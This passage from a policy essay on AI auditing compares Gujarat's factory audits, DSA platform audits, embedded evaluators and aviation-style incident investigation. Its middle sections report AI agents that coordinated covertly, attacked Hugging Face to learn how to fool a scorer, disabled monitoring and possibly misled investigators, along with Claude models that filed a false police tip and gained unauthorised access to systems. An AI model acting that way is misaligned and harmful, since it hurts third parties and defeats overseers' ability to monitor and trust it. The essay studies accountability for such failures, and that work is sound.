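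Yet nearly all of these criteria came from regulators or negotiated codes, not from auditors repeating their work. Where nobody outside the company has written anything specific, the DSA still lets each company decide how to describe the risk. The Commission is investigating whether Grok, X's chatbot, generated sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir report that X's latest risk assessment acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as content people make elsewhere and bring to the platform. Google, by contrast, added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks this year.

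The Commission itself also had to judge TikTok's feed. KPMG gave no opinion in the first round on how TikTok assessed systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating. The Commission's November 2026 finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it. If the Commission confirms it, auditors of other platforms with similar feeds will have a criterion they have lacked since 2024: a risk assessment is inadequate if it ignores how a recommender system affects someone who keeps watching.

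## What makes an outside auditor worth believing?

Under the DSA, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, and X changed its auditor after a critical first report. The best evidence on how much this kind of arrangement distorts audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### An experiment with polluting factories

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. The factory hires an outside firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They take readings from the waste water and the boiler chimney and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Under the court's safeguards, an audit firm can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its staff must have relevant degrees, and it can lose its certificate for filing a false report.

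By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They changed four things for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges came unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second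 year, the fee also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also checked a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers. Nearly three quarters of the reported readings were just below the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were above the limit.

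Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement reduced false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements in the same year reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Since the auditors were the same, the improvement seems to come from the incentives.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, and most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

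Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so their experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that each change needs the others. For example, assigning auditors at random does little if the fee is too low to pay for the readings, and repeat checks are a weak deterrent if lenient auditors still win more clients. Some false reporting continued even with all four changes in place.

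### What carries over to AI

An AI company that picks its own auditor can drop one that is too critical, as factories could under Gujarat's old audit system. That system had several safeguards often suggested for AI audits, including a limit on how long an auditor could keep a client and a threat to remove dishonest auditors. These safeguards did not work while factories chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the results.

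The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI systems. A college could measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a reading similar to the auditor's if the auditor had been honest. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input to an AI system can produce different outputs depending on the version, the settings or chance, and that a system that passed a test last month may behave differently today. A second tester therefore needs access to the same version and enough trials to average out chance variation.

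Suppose a chatbot mentions a helpline in 95% of conversations in which a user hints at suicide. If two honest testers each run 100 conversations, their results will often differ by three percentage points or more. If each runs 10,000, their results will almost never differ by as much as one point. Repeating a test like this is cheap, and repeat checks would probably work much as they did in Gujarat.

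Paying an auditor a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor would not work for matters of judgement. If one auditor considers a company's assessment of emotional dependence thorough and a second finds it thin, neither has falsified anything. The bonus would reward the first for guessing what a colleague is likely to think, which is a poor way to find harms that most people in the field have overlooked.

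New York State's Comptroller did something close to a repeat check of New York City's bias audits, but only because the city's hiring law sets out a formula and a list of duties. A reviewer of an EU platform's risk assessment has much less to compare it with.

The Gujarat regulator also had a legal limit for each pollutant and the power to shut down a plant. An honest auditor of a companion app might report that users spend four hours a day on it, but that would not exceed any legal limit.

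### Auditing a company as well as its models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan so far for auditing *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Miles Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits but does not carry them out. The plan has dozens of co-authors, and not all of them endorse every part.

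Most outside assessments of AI now use only public information and products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, the two usually negotiate a private contract, and the developer can influence what the assessor examines, when, and what it publishes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that assessors often get little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

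Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, protects its models from theft, and uses them internally before release. They warn of *abstraction errors*, which means drawing conclusions about a whole system from a test of one component. A companion chatbot might respond well in every test conversation about self-harm while another part of the app messages lonely users every night to bring them back. An auditor who tests only the model would miss those messages.

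The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, poor information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. The last category includes many undefined harms. For each kind, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors could choose their own metrics and criteria, unlike EY, which accepted Facebook's definitions.

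Audits also differ in how much a reader has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much. Auditors get more access at higher levels, and that access can include a model's internal workings, its training records, minutes of decisions and staff interviews.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
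| AAL-1 | An audit of limited duration that relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | Yes, and it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider access, with fewer assumptions | Risks across all relevant systems and processes, with more confidence | No |
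| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant | No |

The levels would have helped readers of the first DSA audits, who had to work out how little some of the testing could show. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when any of those conditions changes. For example, a result about a chatbot's helpline messages might expire as soon as the company updates the model.

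But the levels grade confidence in the facts, and an auditor judging an undefined harm also needs a criterion for what counts as harm. Take the companion app whose chatbot pleads with users who try to leave. An AAL-4 auditor could establish that the company's usage figures were genuine and that no one had hidden an internal study of the pleading. The auditor would still have to decide whether pleading with a 16-year-old is acceptable, and could compare it only with the company's policy, the law and industry practice. Perhaps none of them addresses the question.

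### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. Some serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, notes that tests of a final model could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming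 harder to monitor.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work within a company, with access similar to its staff's. They resemble the resident inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants, except that those inspectors work for the government. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, the evaluator METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

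Evaluators have also published terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from a network of twelve research organisations, and its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They ask for the following conditions:

- No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it, or makes its pay depend on the findings.
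- The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, after a time-limited process to remove sensitive details.
- The company does not retaliate, through lawsuits for instance, and the evaluators' funding survives an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

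These terms address much of what went wrong in the DSA audits. A company with several evaluators, for example, would find it harder to rely on the most lenient one. But the company still decides whom to invite, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited again has a reason to be lenient even if no payment depends on the result. The signatories ask for protected funding because they see this problem, but such funding does not guarantee future access.

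Working inside a company may also bias evaluators in ways that no contract covers. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial when they become deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of this bias, but auditors there spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend months among the company's engineers.

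In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or disprove them in public. This suits the risk Apollo studies, that a model covertly works against its developers, because a company can claim that its monitoring would detect this. It suits undefined harms less well. If a company has never claimed that its chatbot leaves users' friendships intact, the evaluator has nothing to disprove unless somebody else requires the company to make that claim.

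### When is an evaluator too close to the company?

The Forum had already published a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025. It says the company being evaluated must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific conflicts, such as someone on the evaluation also working for the company or its direct competitors.

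*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses an invented case to show what the checklist misses. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to set up an evaluation group. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, funds the group through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

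One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still correctly stated that nobody worked for both organizations. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not by itself bar the company from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

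Other fields have stricter rules. The journal *PNAS* asks about interests in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. AEF-1 could adopt both rules with little effort.

Disclosure also has limits. In Gujarat, everybody knew that factories paid their auditors, but the reports were still inaccurate. Disclosure helps when readers can discount a report or choose another auditor. A parent who learns that an evaluator once worked for the company being evaluated cannot easily do either.

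Donations can also compromise an evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and that people move freely between them and the AI companies. AVERI said at its launch in January 2026 that its funders included the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and would gain if audits became common. It had also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives.

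Such donations may have more influence on which harms evaluators look for than on what they report, and they do not show that anyone has altered a finding. Bak-Coleman describes the effective-altruist money as nominally aimed at threats to humanity's existence. An evaluator who depends on it has less reason to spend a year studying whether chatbots weaken friendships, even if no donor interferes in any report.

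Strict conflict-of-interest rules also worsen the shortage of auditors. Few people understand how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models, and many of them learned it by working for one. One contributor to METR's report on frontier risks had recently left OpenAI, which the report evaluated. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit work, but also say the number of auditors must grow quickly without lowering quality. These aims conflict in the short term. A compromise might be to let recent former employees explain a system to the audit team while others write the conclusions, much as the heart associations separate discussion from voting.

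### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is too small and unpredictable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would start the fund. An industry-managed fund would prevent one company from cutting off its own evaluator's funding, but the companies could still agree to exclude an evaluator they found troublesome.

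The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a design closer to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, rarely |
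| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a flat rate | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| DSA audits | The platform | The platform | The Commission, if it investigates |
| Embedded evaluators on the Forum's terms | The AI company | Left open, but pay may not depend on findings | Other evaluators, who can publicly disagree |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Fees from the industry | The clearinghouse, which can set standards for auditors |

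The clearinghouse's one large weakness is that companies would opt in to the fees, while the factories in the Gujarat experiment had no choice. A developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers refused to deal with it or a law required the audit.

### Who checks the auditors?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and treats the lack of an answer as a loophole in the White House accord. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. But the gap is real, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

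Financial auditing offers a model. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved false accounts for years, and Andersen soon collapsed too. The US Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit under government supervision. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors an incentive to please them. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed this incentive.

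An *audit standards board* for AI could settle questions that auditors now answer for themselves. It could decide whether an auditor may withhold an opinion because a regulator is already investigating, as BDO did for X, or must report what it found, as FTI had done. It could also require simulated users in every audit of a recommender system. But accountants judge a company's books against detailed accounting rules. A board for AI auditors could improve their methods and discipline careless firms, yet it might still have no comparable rules on dependence or loneliness to enforce.

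*Licensing* goes further, because it prevents anyone without permission from doing audits. Three US states passed laws in 2026 that move in this direction, which the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises:

- Illinois (SB 315) requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on access to information and on publishing the results.
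- California (SB 813) tells a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that check AI companies. A companion law (AB 1405) creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering an AI audit.
- Virginia (HB 797) asks a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

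Only Illinois has ordered the audits themselves. Its law also requires each developer to write and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a major attack. If auditors check a developer against that framework, the developer will again have written much of the standard it is judged by, and the audit may not cover emotional dependence at all.

California's register will at least let buyers see which auditors are operating, information that New York City never had about its bias auditors. How much a listing indicates about an auditor's quality depends on the standards that the working groups write, and low entry requirements could make a weak auditor look official.

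Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers federal bills, executive actions, state laws and the industry's own plans. It notes that people still disagree about the key risks and how they might arise. In a companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a system whose scope is too narrow. The Center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so its warning comes from a group that wants outside assessment to succeed.

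### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark propose *regulatory markets*, in which licensed private regulators pursue outcomes set by government. These regulators would have more power than any auditor has. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one, which would write detailed rules for its clients, inspect the companies and penalise any that broke the rules. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly.

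Private regulators are attractive because they could pay for scarce technical talent and try different methods. One might test models with simulated users, while another might build software that monitors models continuously. Companies would move to whichever regulator achieved the required outcome at the lowest cost. A government could then use expertise it lacks.

When regulators compete for clients, a company has a reason to choose a lenient one. In Gujarat, this kind of competition drove the price of a factory audit below the cost of doing it properly. Hadfield and Clark's safeguard is a government licence, which is worth more to a regulator than any single client. But the threat to withdraw it works only if the government can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one, which requires measuring outcomes.

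Self-driving cars suit the design well. A government could set a maximum number of injuries per hundred million kilometres and count crashes among the cars that each private regulator oversees. If one regulator's clients injured twice as many people as another's on similar roads, the government would have grounds to act without having read either regulator's rules.

Companion chatbots are a much harder case. If the government told private regulators to prevent "unhealthy dependence", it would need a way to compare their results. It could survey users about loneliness, but the apps that one regulator oversees may attract lonelier people. It could set a limit on hours of use, but then regulators would compete to reduce hours, including harmless ones that users enjoy. Without a measure, the strict regulator would lose clients to the lenient one, and the government would have to inspect the rules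 and decisions of both, which would require the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

A government could still use this design for part of the problem. It could license private regulators to prevent clear cases of harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, and measure how often testers posing as children can elicit such responses. For dependence, it could require each regulator to publish its rules and its clients' usage figures, and let a body that answers to voters decide what counts as too much.

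## How can a company answer for a failure that nobody foresaw?

An accident investigator can start work without a criterion, unlike an auditor or a government trying to compare Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. The investigator reconstructs what happened, asks what would have prevented it, and may propose a rule that nobody had thought to write.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. When a controller cleared the plane for its approach, the crew thought it was safe to descend to 1,800 feet, while the controllers thought the crew was still responsible for avoiding terrain. An auditor who had checked either side against the rules a month earlier might have found nothing wrong, because the rules were unclear about who had that responsibility. Members of the investigating board disagreed about who was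 at fault. The regulator could still fix the rule, and pilots must now keep to their last assigned altitude until they reach a charted part of the approach.

A rule that came out of a crash is a fair standard for judging the next flight, but a less fair one for judging the crew that crashed, because they could not have known it. Anyone assigning blame has to ask what the people involved could have foreseen at the time.

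### How aviation learns from its failures

Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported this to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to share such warnings across the industry.

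Pilots, controllers and mechanics who have seen something dangerous send a report to NASA, which runs the system and has no power to punish anyone. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for it. The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date. They alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

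The date stamp matters because a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress separated from the Department of Transportation in 1975, investigates accidents. The FAA, which is part of that department, writes the rules and employs the controllers, so it may itself have contributed to a crash, as the TWA case showed. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute expertise, but it keeps out their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. It publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. The FAA must reply to recommendations addressed to it but may reject them. Federal law forbids using the board's report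 as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

The NTSB therefore supplies evidence, an independent judgement and often a new criterion. It leaves the consequence to regulators, courts and the airlines' customers.

### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no AI equivalent of the NTSB to investigate. OpenAI chose its own outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

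Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 *transcripts*, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received messages that agents had sent one another and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

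The agents had been taking a hacking test in which they had to retrieve a piece of data from practice software as proof of success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face.

METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, which many people assumed they wanted to steal. But the agents believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

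This finding makes it more urgent to remove impossible tasks and to watch for agents trying to deceive a scorer. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have responded by guarding the answers better. OpenAI's own investigation is consistent with this finding. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22%. Auditors would hardly have thought to check what the agents wrongly believed about their scorer before July, but they can now add this to their checklists.

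### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement with OpenAI limited METR to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI supplied one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned fixes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both events were outside the investigation's scope. An air-crash investigator on similar terms could study what the pilots did on the day but not how the airline had trained them or maintained the plane.

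METR could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent's summary omitted that an action was plainly malicious. METR says it cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled it on purpose.

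OpenAI could also delete any non-public information from the report. METR says the deletions removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text points out. More troublingly, METR admits in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for the admission. But the NTSB does not face this problem, because it does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash.

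The investigation was still far better than none. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's work informed the company's analysis, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked key findings. But without METR, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

### What should OpenAI have foreseen?

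OpenAI learned of the attack late. Forlini recounts that Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates those signals to weeks before the breach.

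California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

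Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. The complaint notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so the company had foreseen the general kind of harm. It is much less likely that anyone there expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves to study a scorer. If the law required foresight at that level of detail, almost no company would be liable for a new kind of accident. OpenAI's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a lab can prepare for a problem that every lab has identified.

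California is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and on *public nuisance*, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Public nuisance could matter for diffuse harms because the state would not need to find one badly injured person. No court has yet decided whether it applies to the testing of AI models.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each of two defendants per violation. OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about the value of the model access that METR used in six days. A court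 might instead count every customer OpenAI misled, which would make the penalty far larger.

One question that METR's terms ruled out was whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The public learned that there had been 80 incidents through a state investigation that used subpoenas.

### Anthropic reports on itself

Anthropic had not been sued or attacked when it carried out the investigation it published on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes how Claude, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their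 request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam, and no detective received it.

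Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police complained about the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). In a statement, they reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic was judging what detectives did with the tip, and by that measure the impact was minimal. The police objected to a company sending false information to a murder inquiry and taking 81 days to say so. An outside investigator could have divided those days into the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell anyone, since each delay needs a different remedy. Aviation treats a near miss as serious because of what could have happened, and the investigator could likewise have asked what prevented the harm here. If it was only a spam filter in Philadelphia, the next police force might not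 have one.

An outsider might also find cases that the company has overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July of that year, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Preparing for outside review had exposed the gap before METR examined anything.

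An investigator from outside the company may still have played a part in the failure. In another case, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. The institute itself reported the incident in August and has since changed the practice. But it was investigating a test it had designed, much like the FAA investigating its own controllers.

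### Incident databases and duties to report

Most AI failures get no investigation, and the nearest thing to a public record of them is in databases. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect incidents from the news.

Both databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. A false tip about a murder makes national news, while a benefits office that quietly rejects too many claims may never be reported. Contributing is voluntary, so a company need not report its own failures. The agencies that Anthropic left unnamed could be listed only as an anonymous group.

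The databases also don't record how much people use each system. Suppose one lists 40 incidents involving a chatbot with 20 million users and ten involving a chatbot with one million. The second chatbot has ten incidents per million users and the first has two, even though the first has four times as many incidents in total. Reports to ASRS are also voluntary, and NASA warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is. Aviation can calculate a rate for accidents, however, because reporting them is mandatory and it has a good count of flights. AI companies rarely publish comparable figures on how much their systems are used.

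Legal duties to report could fill some of these gaps. Since January 2026, a California law (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute this, because METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

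The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the Commission.

All these duties start with an event. If a teenager grows lonelier over a year of talking to a companion chatbot, there is no day from which to count the 15 days. A law could instead require a company to report when a figure changes, for example when the share of its under-18 users who spend more than four hours a day on the app rises by half within three months. This would catch some slow harms, but only those for which somebody has already chosen a proxy.

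The NTSB also conducts safety studies to look for patterns across many accidents. A similar board for AI could study companion apps without waiting for a death, and could demand usage records that researchers now lack.

### Should an honest report protect the company that makes it?

People report more when it is safe to do so. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many from pilots describing their own mistakes. By contrast, Boone reports that California's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own disclosures. It cites an October announcement that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring, and a later research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. Lawyers at other AI companies may well conclude that it is safer to publish less.

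The threat of liability may also have made OpenAI more guarded with the state than with METR. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but according to the complaint, it answered the attorney general's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint is one side's account, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

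The first argument for liability is that the risk from an AI company's tests can fall on others. A pilot who reports a near miss was on the plane and so has a strong reason to want the problem fixed. OpenAI's test, however, put Hugging Face at risk, and Anthropic's could have wasted murder detectives' time. If admitting a failure carries no penalty, a company may keep apologising rather than slow its tests down. People who suffer losses also need compensation, which recommendations do not provide.

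Families sue airlines after crashes and the FAA fines companies, so aviation is less forgiving than its reputation suggests. The law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, but lawyers can still use much of the factual evidence that its investigators collect. Investigating crashes and holding companies accountable can coexist because different bodies do each under different rules.

AI regulators could copy this division. Under a scheme like ASRS, an OpenAI researcher who noticed the message boards in May could have reported them confidentially to an outside body, which might have warned other developers two months before the attack. The scheme would have given no protection for the attack itself. But ASRS mainly protects individuals who make honest mistakes, and a company that wanted immunity for 80 losses of control would be asking for much more. Legislators would have little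 reason to grant it unless investigators could also compel the company to hand over its records, as the NTSB can. Otherwise the company would get immunity in return for only what it chose to reveal.

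## Can a company create a body that overrules it?

OpenAI chose METR and Redwood for a single investigation and decided which questions they could study. Some technology companies have gone further and set up permanent bodies that can reverse their decisions. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a post on Facebook or Instagram. A trust appoints most of Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI.

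Suzanne Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, draws on that experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) to ask what oversight of AI developers would require. The title alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A company that creates an oversight body also tries to bind itself before it is tempted. But Odysseus's crew would have died if they had released him, whereas the members of an oversight body may lose their funding if they refuse to give in to the company.

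### Choices that decide how strong the body is

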